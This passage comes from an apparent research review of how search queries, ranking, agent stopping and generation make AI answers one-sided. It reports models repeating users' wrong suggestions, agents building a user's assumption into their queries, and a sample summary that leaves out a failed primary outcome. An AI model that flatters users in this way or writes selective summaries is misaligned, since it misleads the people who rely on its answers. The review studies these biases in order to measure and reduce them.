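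Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned 1,658 people to opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". The groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned search on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. They also ran a check in which participants thought they were seeing results for different caffeine searches, but all saw the same page. Beliefs did not differ between these groups, so the effect came from the search results rather than reading a slanted search term.

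This is good evidence that opposite wordings can retrieve different evidence from the same search engine. It is less clear how far people's own wording misleads them. In a study of 751 people, each extra point of prior belief about caffeine predicted an extra 0.64 points of belief after people searched in their own words, and 0.55 points after they searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The broader search weakened the link between prior and later belief, but most of it remained.

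Not every search is this sensitive. Stafford got conflicting answers from Google by asking whether Sheffield was a safe city and whether it was an unsafe one, but others who tried similar searches did not.

In many products, a language model rewrites the query before the search. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated Fayyaz and colleagues' tests with model-written queries, using six retrievers and 200 pairs of documents for each of four shortcuts. Simple rewriting cut the average size of the *t*-statistic from 8.72 to 4.02. But much of this drop seems to have come from noisier scores, which lower a *t*-statistic even if the retriever still relies on the shortcut. The correlation between a document's score and the position of the answer rose from its low starting value of 0.11. On the test that combined the shortcuts, rewriting made almost no difference.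 The three retrievers reported chose the document with the answer in 0% to 2% of pairs before rewriting and in 0% to 3.6% after.

Another method, HyDE, has the language model write an imaginary passage that answers the query, and the retriever then looks for real text that resembles it. HyDE raised one retriever's share of correct choices on the combined test from 2% to 20%, though two others reached only 2.8% and 4%. Training the language model on the source article beforehand raised the first retriever's share to 26%, but an ordinary system can't do this because it doesn't have the article before retrieval.

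HyDE might also make a search more one-sided. To write a passage that answers "Does the supplement lower blood pressure?", the model will usually have to pick an answer, and the search then favours text that resembles that passage. Goyal and colleagues used questions with a single factual answer, so their results can't show whether this happens. The nearest evidence comes from Xiao and Yu, who found that GPT-5.6 Luna's search results contained less counter-evidence after a user made a wrong suggestion. At least some models, then, carry a user's assumption into the queries they write, and a search agent may do so over many rounds.

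### How much of the lean comes from the ranking

The evidence that relevance ranking by itself favours confirming text is currently weak. None of these experiments shows that, for a neutral query, supporting passages outrank equally relevant contrary ones. Avigad and colleagues' results are the best reason to suspect that they do, but those results concern the answer a model expects rather than the claim a user makes. Because ranking rewards matching words, it can amplify a slant already in the query. It is then hard to say whether the ranking or the query is more to blame, since someone who searches for "Nuclear energy is bad" has asked for pages that argue this.

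A better test would use a collection with equal numbers of supporting and contradicting passages, matched for length and style, and ask each question in neutral, affirming and denying forms. If the neutral questions retrieved more passages from one side, that would show a bias in the ranking. If the balance changed with the wording, that would show the effect of the query. Researchers could then add copies of the supporting passages, or remove some of the contradicting ones, to see how much the collection contributes. This test would measure only which passages reach the generator, not how the finished answer uses them.

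Until someone runs such a test, changing the query is a better-supported remedy than changing the retriever. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that alternated results for a participant's own query with results for a broad one, and participants rated the mixed list about as useful and relevant as an ordinary one. But extra queries won't help if a later step misinterprets the results. The GE HealthCare system scored 0.023 on contradictions even though it searched for each claim with 25 negatively worded queries.

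## Experiments on search agents: how early finds steer later reading

A search agent reads the results of one search before it writes the next query, so if the first results favor one side, everything it reads afterwards can favor that side too.

### The search loop

If the first search about the supplement turns up a favourable trial, that trial can shape the agent's next query, which papers it opens and when it stops. But the agent can also correct course. The trial's report might mention the failed trials, and the agent might then look them up. A query worded around a claim can also turn up evidence against it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which measures confirmation bias in language models, notes a similar point about a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people guessed a hidden rule about sets of three numbers and tested their guess by proposing more sets. A set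 that fits the guess can still disprove it if the true rule is narrower. In the rule-guessing games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), however, a larger share of tests that fit the guess strongly predicted that a model would fail, though the designers expected such tests to be mostly uninformative in their games.

### The pool average and the opened average

Xiao and colleagues measure steering by comparing what an agent read with what it could have read. Each document *i* in a pool of *N* gets a score *Y*ᵢ between −1 (fully against the claim) and 1 (fully for it). The pool average is

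θ* = (1/*N*) × (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ), where *n* = *N*

The opened average is the same calculation over only the documents the agent opened. If each favourable supplement trial scores +1 and each failed trial −1, the pool average is (3 − 9)/12 = −0.5. If an agent opens the three favourable trials and one failed trial, its opened average is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5.

The experiments gave every document equal weight in these averages, so a trial of 50 people would count as much as a trial of 5,000. The method would allow other weights if researchers fixed them in advance.

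The scoring rule also matters. Many of the experiments used MS2, a collection of medical studies grouped by systematic review, where a study's score is the probability that it found a significant increase in an outcome minus the probability that it found a significant decrease. A study that clearly found no difference scores about zero. If we scored the supplement trials this way, counting a fall in blood pressure as positive, the nine failures would score 0 and the pool average would be +0.25. This would look like mild support for the supplement, even though the trials taken together count against it.

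### The same documents in a different order

Xiao and colleagues tested whether order matters by keeping each question's pool of documents fixed and ranking either the supporting or the opposing ones first. Two open models (Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B) searched for four rounds on 200 MS2 questions, which had 3,169 studies in total. The average score of the documents they opened differed by 0.24 between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1.

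On a separate set of 200 MS2 questions, the difference was only about 0.04. This may be partly because the team averaged repeated runs before comparing them, which removes some of the chance differences between single runs. In another of the team's analyses, averaging alone cut a gap from 0.29 to 0.16. The effect of ranking on medical questions could therefore be quite small.

The effect was larger on PERSPECTRUM, a collection of debatable claims with documents for and against each one. The team ran a public agent called Open Deep Research on 36 of these claims, with two rankings and three repetitions, for 216 runs of four searches each. After two documents, the average stance of the documents the agent had opened differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. These averages missed the pool average by 0.57, but most of that error probably came from reading so little, since two random documents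 from an evenly split pool would miss its average by 0.5 on average.

The gap between rankings is better evidence of steering. The two runs in each pair began from the same state, with the same first query and the same random draws, and the software reused the model's earlier reply whenever an input recurred. Any later difference therefore came from the ranking. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 63.9% of pairs and the sequence of documents in 75.0%. This shows that what the agent read changed its later queries. It doesn't show that the new queries were slanted, since two neutral queries can also differ.

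The size of the gap depends partly on how strongly the researchers made the search ranking favour one side, which they set using separate tasks. Because the ranking favoured that side in every round, the experiment can't separate the effect of the first document from the effect of later search results that favoured the same side.

Xiao and Yu tested whether the order of documents on the first page of results affected models' answers. In their fictional worlds, that page always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They swapped the right-answer and wrong-answer documents and changed nothing else. Putting the wrong-answer document first made nine of ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the tenth model's result unclear. When the models received all the relevant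 evidence in full, without having to search, the order had a detectable effect on only one of them.

This experiment also partly addresses the objection that Xiao and colleagues tested only small open models. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the right document, but did so in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't. But the agents had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, so they had little chance to recover from a bad start.

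### Choosing documents and deciding to stop

Xiao and colleagues also tested selection and stopping separately. Documents were chosen either by the agent or at random, and the agent either decided when to stop or ran for a fixed ten rounds. Two models ran all four combinations three times on 200 MS2 questions, for a total of 4,800 runs. When the agents decided when to stop, they did so after about five rounds.

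The team then tested whether each effect recurred when they repeated the same question. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the differences between questions recur exactly and 0 if they are all chance. It was about 0.68 for selection and 0.10 for stopping. When the agent's choices tilted the evidence one way on a question, they therefore tended to tilt it the same way again, while the effect of stopping was mostly unpredictable. These figures appear to describe the average of three runs. By the standard conversion, the correlation for a single run would be about 0.41 for selection and 0.04 for stopping, so one run is weak evidence of how an agent will usually treat a question.

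Early stopping can still do harm despite its low figure, because the figure measures how repeatable the effect is, not how large. An agent that stops after a few documents will sometimes miss the evidence on one side and sometimes on the other. These errors may average out over many runs, but each user sees only one answer.

The point at which an agent stops searching seems to matter more if an early document directly states an answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 questions that an agent could answer only by combining several records, such as shipping logs and safety certificates. The researchers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer and left all the true records in place. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without it, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 81.7% to 15.7%. Models that accepted the false answer tended to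 search less and see fewer of the records, but some accepted it even after their searches had returned evidence that refuted it.

A simple model from the same paper shows how a modest tendency to stop can do this. Suppose an agent must complete *m* more steps to refute the false answer, and has a chance *s* of stopping before each one. Even if it always rejects the false answer once it has the refutation, it will give that answer with probability

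1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each step and five steps to go, the chance that it stops before completing them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before it uses the budget up.

The evidence on whether agents generally stop too early is mixed. *HALT* (2026) automatically checked whether an agent had found evidence for every part of a question. A 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before passing this check on 51%, 64% and 79% of the questions in three datasets. But *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on harder questions and found that they often came across useful evidence early, then kept searching with little result. Longer searches were only weakly associated with better answers. For the supplement, five more rounds would help if the agent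 looked for failed trials, but probably not if it repeated its earlier queries.

### Correcting for unopened documents

If an agent reads a biased sample of documents, statisticians can sometimes correct for the bias, as pollsters do when a survey reaches too few young people. Xiao and colleagues' method, CESS, does this using a log of how likely the agent was to select each document.

Suppose an agent opens one of the 12 trials, with a 25% chance of opening each of the three favourable trials and about a 2.8% chance of opening each of the nine failures. If a favourable trial scores +1 and a failed one −1, the average score over many runs is +0.5. Dividing each opened trial's score by 12 times its chance of selection corrects this bias. A favourable trial then counts as 1/(12 × 0.25) = 0.33, and a failed one as −1/(12 × 0.028) = −3. The corrected average is 0.75 × 0.33 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.5,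 which equals the average of all 12 trials.

A single run, however, gives either 0.33 or −3, never −0.5, and −3 isn't a possible average. CESS therefore starts from a prediction of every document's score, made before the search, and uses the opened documents to correct the prediction's errors. It also adjusts for the chance that the agent would have stopped before reaching a given round, then pulls the result partway towards a steadier estimate, usually the original prediction.

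The calculation requires knowing how many documents are in the pool and the chance of opening each one, which must be above zero. Nobody knows either figure for the open web. If a product always opens the top result, every other page has zero chance of being opened, and weighting can't make up for the pages it never opens. CESS then reports a range. If three of the 12 trials were unreachable and the other nine averaged −0.33, the pool average could lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0. In one simulation, agents could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The range contained the true value all 16,000 times, but it must have covered about 96% of the scale, which makes it almost useless.

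The correction's accuracy also varies. In the Open Deep Research runs, it reduced the error after two documents from 0.57 to 0.23, but the prediction made before the search already had an error of 0.24. On MS2 the error fell from 0.174 to 0.158. In PERSPECTRUM searches of up to ten rounds, CESS had an error of 0.31, while guessing the average from other questions had an error of 0.28. CESS also got the direction of the evidence wrong in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the uncorrected average.

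Even a perfect correction can't show what the search method caused, because the correction removes the difference between searches that we want to measure. In the 4,800 runs, differences between corrected estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.27 with the selection effects that the team measured directly. To learn what a ranking or selection rule does, researchers have to change it and compare what the agent opens.

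### Committing to one line of search

Early finds can also fix an agent on one candidate answer. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions from each of several test sets and labelled every failed run by the earliest stage at which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts on the web, about 78% of failures began with the choice of what to explore. On GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks for assistants, about 6% did, and more came when the agent put its findings together.

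Early commitment is therefore mainly a risk when the first results leave several directions open. Across five runs of the same question on BrowseComp, the average overlap (1 means identical) between the runs' queries fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA, it stayed above 0.54.

The agents that succeeded on BrowseComp tended to investigate specific candidates and switch between them. Runs that investigated specific candidates but rarely switched succeeded only 25% of the time, and runs that switched often but searched vaguely succeeded 26% of the time. These are correlations, and hard questions may cause both the poor search habits and the failures.

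Xiao and Yu provide experimental evidence that earlier work can keep an agent on the same line of search. They gave models a record of either ten search steps that led to a dead end or ten irrelevant steps of about the same length. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the irrelevant steps, but in 23.5% after the dead end. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven other models, and one model showed no drop. It made no detectable difference whether the record described the work as the model's own or someone else's.

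Zhou and colleagues' remedy, HypoSearch, has the agent list up to five possible directions before committing to one. Separate branches investigate each direction, and a final step compares the evidence. On a small set of BrowseComp questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer reached 58.3%. All the scores on this set are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that it has 60 questions. If so, HypoSearch beat the best alternative by one question for each of the three models tested. Its clearer advantage is that it used about a third fewer tool calls than five full runs.

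Most of these questions have a single correct answer, so a "direction" usually means a candidate answer, and the results provide little evidence about balance. The tasks most like writing a balanced report were open-ended research tasks, on which HypoSearch scored between 0.9 and 4.9 points higher than a single run. For the supplement, one branch could look for trials that found a benefit and another for trials that found none. The study did not test whether that makes the final answer more representative.

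### When the conversation already contains a wrong answer

An agent can also start from an answer that someone has suggested. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* took wrong answers that four open models had given without any evidence, and put each one back into the conversation as a suggestion. The models then received passages but couldn't search. Partial evidence meant relevant passages that didn't contain the correct answer, roughly what an agent has halfway through a search. The table shows how often the models repeated the suggestion when they committed to an answer.

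| Evidence supplied | "My best guess is…" | "The answer is…" | User is certain and asks for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| Passages on the topic only | 58.6% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Partial evidence | 29.5% | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| Passages with the answer | 2.7% | 9.2% | 16.2% |

Partial evidence made the models less likely to repeat the suggested answer, but they often still did. Some repetition is unsurprising, because the suggested answers were the models' own guesses, which they might have made again anyway. But that can't explain the difference between the first two columns, where the evidence and the suggested answer were the same and only the confidence of the wording changed. The table leaves out cases where a model declined to answer. With partial evidence, Gemma declined 42.6% of the time and Nemotron 0.2%.

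Nemotron accounts for most of the errors in the last row. Even when its input contained the answer, its accuracy fell from 73.2% without a suggestion to 40.3% when the user insisted. Accuracy also fell for gpt-oss, from 94.9% to 82.4%, but more often because it declined to answer than because it agreed with the user.

When the researchers let two of the models search, the suggestion had little effect on what they found. When a Qwen3.5 run with the wrong suggestion was compared with one without it, 63.9% of the retrieved pages appeared in only one of the two runs. For two runs without any suggestion, the figure was 63.8%. Yet the suggestion raised the share of runs that gave the suggested answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned far less counter-evidence after a wrong suggestion. Luna put the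 suggested name into 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when nobody had suggested it, and its search tool matched keywords in a collection of fewer than 30 documents. Such queries may do less damage with a larger collection and a dense retriever.

With 20 results per search instead of five, the share of answer-bearing pages found rose 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (with a margin of error of about 5.5 either way). In a smaller experiment (about 25 questions per model), the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents still opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Placing the decisive passage directly in the conversation, instead of an irrelevant one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of rounds in 19 of 51 runs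 and gave no answer.

Telling an agent to look for evidence against its leading answer has had mixed results. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, this instruction made GPT-5.6 Sol open counter-evidence more often after a wrong suggestion. The share of runs in which it did so rose by 39.5 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 40 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened counter-evidence about as often as before. For MiniMax M2.5, the share of runs with counter-evidence opened rose by 7 points, but accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

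## Experiments on writing: what models do with conflicting passages they were given

Even when the generator has all 12 supplement trials in its prompt, its answer can cover only the three favourable ones. Researchers have looked at three possible reasons. The model may have learned in training that the supplement works, and may favour passages that agree (prior belief). It may give some passages more weight because of how they are written or how closely they match the question (passage features). Or it may give whichever answer more passages support (composition).

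If the prompt contains all 12 trials, nine of which failed, the mix of trials should tilt the answer toward the failures, so an answer that omits them needs another explanation. If the prompt contains only four trials and three are favourable, the mix alone could produce the one-sided answer.

### Early tests of prior belief

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model first answered factual questions without sources and wrote a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. The team dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own passage, since it probably had no firm answer. In the main test, the models saw passages for one or both answers and had to pick an answer or "uncertain". The table shows how often three of the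 models kept their original answer, excluding "uncertain" replies.

| Passages supporting the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The models readily gave up their answer when nothing in the prompt supported it. But when one passage supported its answer and two contradicted it, GPT-4 still kept the answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

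The table lets us separate the effect of a model's prior belief from the effect of the mix of passages. A model that did not favour its own answer would follow a two-to-one majority equally often whether the majority supported that answer or contradicted it, so its figures for "1 of 3" and "2 of 3" would add up to 100. The figures add up to 141 for GPT-4, 116 for ChatGPT and 95 for Llama2-70B, so on these questions GPT-4 clearly favoured its own answer and Llama2-70B did not.

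This lean may come partly from style as well as belief, because the models had written some of the passages that supported their own answers and may favour that style. The lean is also sometimes justified. For example, a model should reject the opposing passage that claimed the capital of the Kingdom of France was Néma. But GPT-4's memory was unreliable overall, since it got 48.7% of the original questions wrong without sources.

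The order of the passages strongly affected some models. PaLM2 kept its answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% of the time when the opposing one did, while GPT-4's rate hardly changed. Newer models may be less sensitive to order, since it affected only one of the ten that Xiao and Yu gave all the evidence.

### Early tests of passage features

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used GPT-4 to write yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and found real web pages for each side through Google searches. They then gave five models one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph at a time, in both orders, and had them answer yes or no from those texts alone. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer matched the paragraph's.

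In every model except GPT-4, a paragraph's win rate rose strongly with the similarity between its vector and the question's. To test what affected win rates, the team edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding a line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had no effect or lowered it. The models' own ratings of how convincing the paragraphs were barely correlated with the win rates.

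The experiment measured similarity with a dense retriever's score, so the similarity to the query that gets a passage past the cut-off may also sway the model that reads it. If a query used the words "supplement lowers blood pressure", a paper with that title might be both more likely to be retrieved and more likely to influence the answer. This is an inference, and the experiment can't show how much evidence the effect would remove from a normal answer, because a model that must answer yes or no has to reject one paragraph, whereas a written answer could report both.

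### How often ordinary searches return conflicting pages

To measure how often generators face such conflicts, Liu, Ning and colleagues later collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 factual questions that should have a single answer (*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, 2024). Annotators read each result separately and noted whether the results gave different answers. About 25% of the questions had at least two answers, and 10% had at least three.

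The definition of conflict is loose, because two pages can give different answers without contradicting each other. Only one annotator labelled each question, and a team member who rechecked 50 of them had only moderate agreement with the original labels on whether there was a conflict (a kappa of 0.615). Even so, a generator will probably often be given passages that disagree, especially on debated subjects rather than simple facts.

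Choosing the majority answer would not resolve most of these conflicts. The annotators' most common reason for choosing an answer was that most pages gave it, but at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicts.

### Whether answers report a disagreement

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, tested what models write when they receive real search results. They collected 458 questions, with about nine results each, and had annotators sort the questions into five types that call for different kinds of answer. A model should answer directly if the results agree, and combine them if they give compatible parts of an answer. It should prefer current information to outdated information, and ignore misinformation. If the results contain conflicting opinions or research findings, it should describe the disagreement neutrally.

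The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in thinking mode, wrote the right kind of answer when it was given an ordinary prompt, when it first classified the conflict itself, and when it was given the correct classification.

| What the search results contain | Questions | Ordinary prompt | Model classifies first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
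| Compatible partial answers | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, the model mishandled nearly two-thirds of the contested questions. Cattan and colleagues read 40 faulty answers of all types and found that those on contested questions either gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one. Yet across the whole test, the search results supported 96.2% of the model's factual sentences. Most of these one-sided answers would therefore pass a check of whether the sources support each sentence.

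The score on contested questions doubled when the model classified the conflict first. The model and the passages stayed the same, so prior belief, passage features and composition can't explain the gain. The model could describe the disagreement but often did not unless the prompt made it look for one. It may treat an ordinary question as a request for a single direct answer. When it looked for conflict, it handled slightly fewer of the uncontested questions correctly.

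These percentages measure whether an answer acknowledges a debate, not whether it weighs the evidence well. An answer that correctly concluded that nine good trials outweigh three might fail, because the standard requires a neutral summary. The judge was also a Gemini model, though it agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 sampled answers. The team chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive one-sided answers.

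### Training models to take notes on each passage

Training might make a model look for disagreement by default, rather than only when a prompt tells it to. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models to write notes before answering. For each document, the model records the key fact and whether the document supports an answer fully, partly or not at all. It then classifies any conflict among the documents, using the same five types as Cattan and colleagues, and either writes a cited answer or declines because the evidence is insufficient.

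The trained models improved most clearly at deciding when to decline to answer. On a test of 736 examples, they scored at least 0.826 on a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's refusals that were right with the share of necessary refusals it made. The untrained models scored at most 0.429. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because the unanswerable questions in the training and test sets came from the same published collection. But two models trained on the same examples without the notes did worse when the prompt was short, so the notes seem to help.

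The results on reporting counter-evidence are weaker than those on declining to answer. In seven of eight comparisons, training led models to handle each type of conflict in the right way more often. Llama-3.1-8B's score, for example, rose from 0.721 to 0.805 with the longest prompt. However, the judge models that produced these scores agreed only moderately with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.41). Training also did not consistently help the models reach the right answer on questions that had one.

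Like a search log, the notes could still help an auditor see whether a model had read a trial and then left it out.

### Pages that a model finds but doesn't use

A model can also run a successful search without reading the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed since their training. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. With its own search tool, Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched.

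The team then gave Luna and six open-model set-ups the same ten results for each question, always including a page with the current answer. Replies were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model didn't open a page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. This doesn't prove that skipping pages caused the errors, because models may open pages for some kinds of questions more than others.

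Putting the page directly into the prompt was a better test. Of about 50 outdated claims about sport, gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 and gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 when they had to find the page themselves. With the page in the prompt, gemma-4-31b endorsed none and gpt-oss-20b endorsed one. These two models could use the evidence once they had it, so their main problem was finding it. The smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 errors to eight.

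To study the remaining errors, Walters and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations. They asked which club a player belonged to, in a prompt that named his old club and included a current Wikipedia page naming the new one. They used two techniques to convert the model's state at each layer into scores for the two clubs. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club led early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final ones. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b the old club led from the start. So the page had affected the calculation even when it didn't change the answer. But the team only observed these scores without altering them, so the pattern doesn't establish a cause. And because the prompt itself named the old club, that club's lead could reflect either the model's memory or its reliance on the prompt.

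When the team asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers, compared with six of 694 for current answers. Checking whether the cited page supports the answer would catch these errors.

Relying on snippets could affect answers to contested questions as well as questions about outdated facts, even though contested questions may not have one correct answer. Cattan and colleagues found that Google's snippets often omitted the context needed to understand a conflict. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave seemingly contradictory dates, such as 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full pages showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A snippet could also hide a real conflict if it gave a trial's aim but not its result.

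### Changing the share of one-sided documents

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of composition. It used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and varied the share of accurate but one-sided documents in the collection. The added documents all supported the position in question in one version and all opposed it in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 received the five highest-ranked documents for each question and wrote a short answer using only those. Another model labelled each answer +1 if it supported the position, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table gives the average label, with 95% confidence intervals.

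| Added share of documents on the topic | Added documents support the position | Added documents oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 (0.014 to 0.215) | −0.129 (−0.234 to −0.019) |
| 11.9% | +0.230 (0.124 to 0.335) | −0.197 (−0.301 to −0.086) |
| 14.4% | +0.297 (0.187 to 0.409) | −0.234 (−0.343 to −0.119) |
| 18.9% | +0.373 (0.260 to 0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) |

Each increase in the dose moved the average further, in both directions. The intervals for neighbouring doses overlap, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the overall trend is clear. In a separate test on the same questions without the added documents, the average was +0.043, so the highest dose moved it by about 0.33 towards support or 0.37 towards opposition.

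A rough calculation suggests that most of the amplification happened in retrieval, and that the generator largely passed on the mix of documents it received. If the original documents on a topic were evenly split, adding 18.9% on one side would shift the average stance of the collection by 0.19. Of the five documents the model received, an average of 1.74 were added ones when these supported the position, and 1.42 when they opposed it. If the added documents replaced a balanced mix, they shifted the average stance of the five by 1.74/5 = 0.35 or 1.42/5 = 0.28. The answers shifted about as much as the five documents and nearly twice as much as the collection.

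Four other models showed the same pattern at the highest dose. Their averages ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 when the added documents supported the position, and from −0.095 to −0.424 when they opposed it. Gemma-4-31B, at −0.095, moved much less towards opposition than the others.

An answer should change when the evidence does, so a change in stance is not in itself an error. But five documents can represent the collection poorly. The average score also doesn't show whether individual answers are balanced. It would be zero even if half of the answers argued only in favour and half only against.

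Instructions helped less here than in Cattan and colleagues' experiment. When Yang and colleagues told the model that its documents might be imbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides, the average at the highest dose moved only from +0.373 to +0.256 in one direction and from −0.325 to −0.291 in the other. Fixing the number of documents from each side had a larger effect. This makes sense if the main problem was missing evidence, because an instruction can't supply documents the model never received.

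### Telling the three explanations apart

The composition of the set of passages has the strongest support as an explanation for models' answers. Yang and colleagues asked the same questions with documents added to one side or the other, and the answers moved in opposite directions. A model's fixed belief about a question can't explain both shifts. Passage features might explain part of them, because a language model wrote the added documents and their style may have made them unusually persuasive. But models in Xie and colleagues' experiment also generally sided with the answer that more passages supported.

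The best evidence that a passage's features affect its win rate is Wan and colleagues' editing experiment. They changed the wording of one paragraph while keeping the question, the model and the opposing paragraphs the same, so neither the model's prior beliefs nor the mix of passages can explain the change in win rates. Their models are now old, and the effect may be smaller when a model reads ten passages and can write a full answer.

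The evidence that prior belief affects a model's answers is less clear. GPT-4 still favored its own answer when both sides had the same number of passages, which rules out composition but leaves style as a possible cause. Researchers can remove prior belief by inventing the subject of the question, as Xiao and Yu did with their fictional worlds. Running the same test with a real supplement and an invented one, while keeping the wording and number of passages fixed, would show how much a supplement's reputation affects the answer.

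All of this assumes that the model can tell which passages disagree, and experiments often make that easier than it is in practice. Xie and colleagues used passages that each flatly asserted a different answer. Wan and colleagues dropped any paragraph whose stance the tested model misread. Reviewers sampled the documents that Yang and colleagues added and judged every one to be clearly one-sided. Real trials differ in their doses, patients and outcomes, so a conflict between them can be harder to spot. Even after Wan and colleagues' filtering, two pages that seemed to disagree about whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics were about different sweeteners.

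In Cattan and colleagues' test, the best model correctly identified the type of conflict only 65.3% of the time. A model that doesn't identify the nine failed trials as counter-evidence may leave them out, or even cite them as support, regardless of what it learned in training or how many of them are in its prompt.

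## What AI summaries leave out of a single paper

The evidence for and against a claim often appears in the same paper. In a trial, a treatment can fail to improve the primary outcome, the measurement researchers chose in advance to judge it by, but improve a secondary one. A trial can also find a benefit along with serious side effects, or an effect in one subgroup but none overall. A model that summarizes such a paper still has to select which findings to report, even though it has no conflicting documents to reconcile.

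### A true summary of a failed trial

Here is an invented abstract for another trial of the blood pressure supplement:

> We randomly assigned 600 adults with high blood pressure to take the supplement or a placebo for 24 weeks. Average 24-hour blood pressure, the primary outcome, fell by 0.5 mmHg more with the supplement (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.1). Of eight secondary outcomes, only blood pressure measured in the clinic clearly differed, falling by 2.9 mmHg more with the supplement (0.7 to 5.1). Among the 140 participants over 65, 24-hour pressure fell by 4.0 mmHg more with the supplement (0.7 to 7.3). Dizziness led 54 of the 300 people on the supplement to stop taking it, compared with 18 of the 300 on the placebo.

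An AI system might summarize it like this:

> In a 24-week randomized trial of 600 adults with high blood pressure, the supplement lowered blood pressure measured in the clinic by 2.9 mmHg more than a placebo. In participants over 65, it also lowered 24-hour average blood pressure by 4.0 mmHg more than the placebo.

Both sentences are accurate and would pass a support check, but they suggest that the supplement works, which the trial failed to show. The table shows what happens if we restore the omitted findings one at a time.

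| Restored finding | What a careful reader would now conclude |
|---|---|
| Three times as many people stopped because of dizziness | The supplement works but can cause dizziness |
| Seven other secondary outcomes showed no clear difference | The supplement may work, but the clinic result could be luck |
| The primary outcome showed no clear difference | The trial did not show that the supplement works |

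Leaving out the primary outcome is what reverses the message. The summary would have to include it and identify it as primary, because a reader who saw it as one of three results might count two in favour and one against.

The overall result also changes how we should read the subgroup. If both treatment groups had the same mix of ages, the supplement's average advantage among the 460 younger participants was

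(600 × 0.5 − 140 × 4.0) / 460 ≈ −0.6 mmHg

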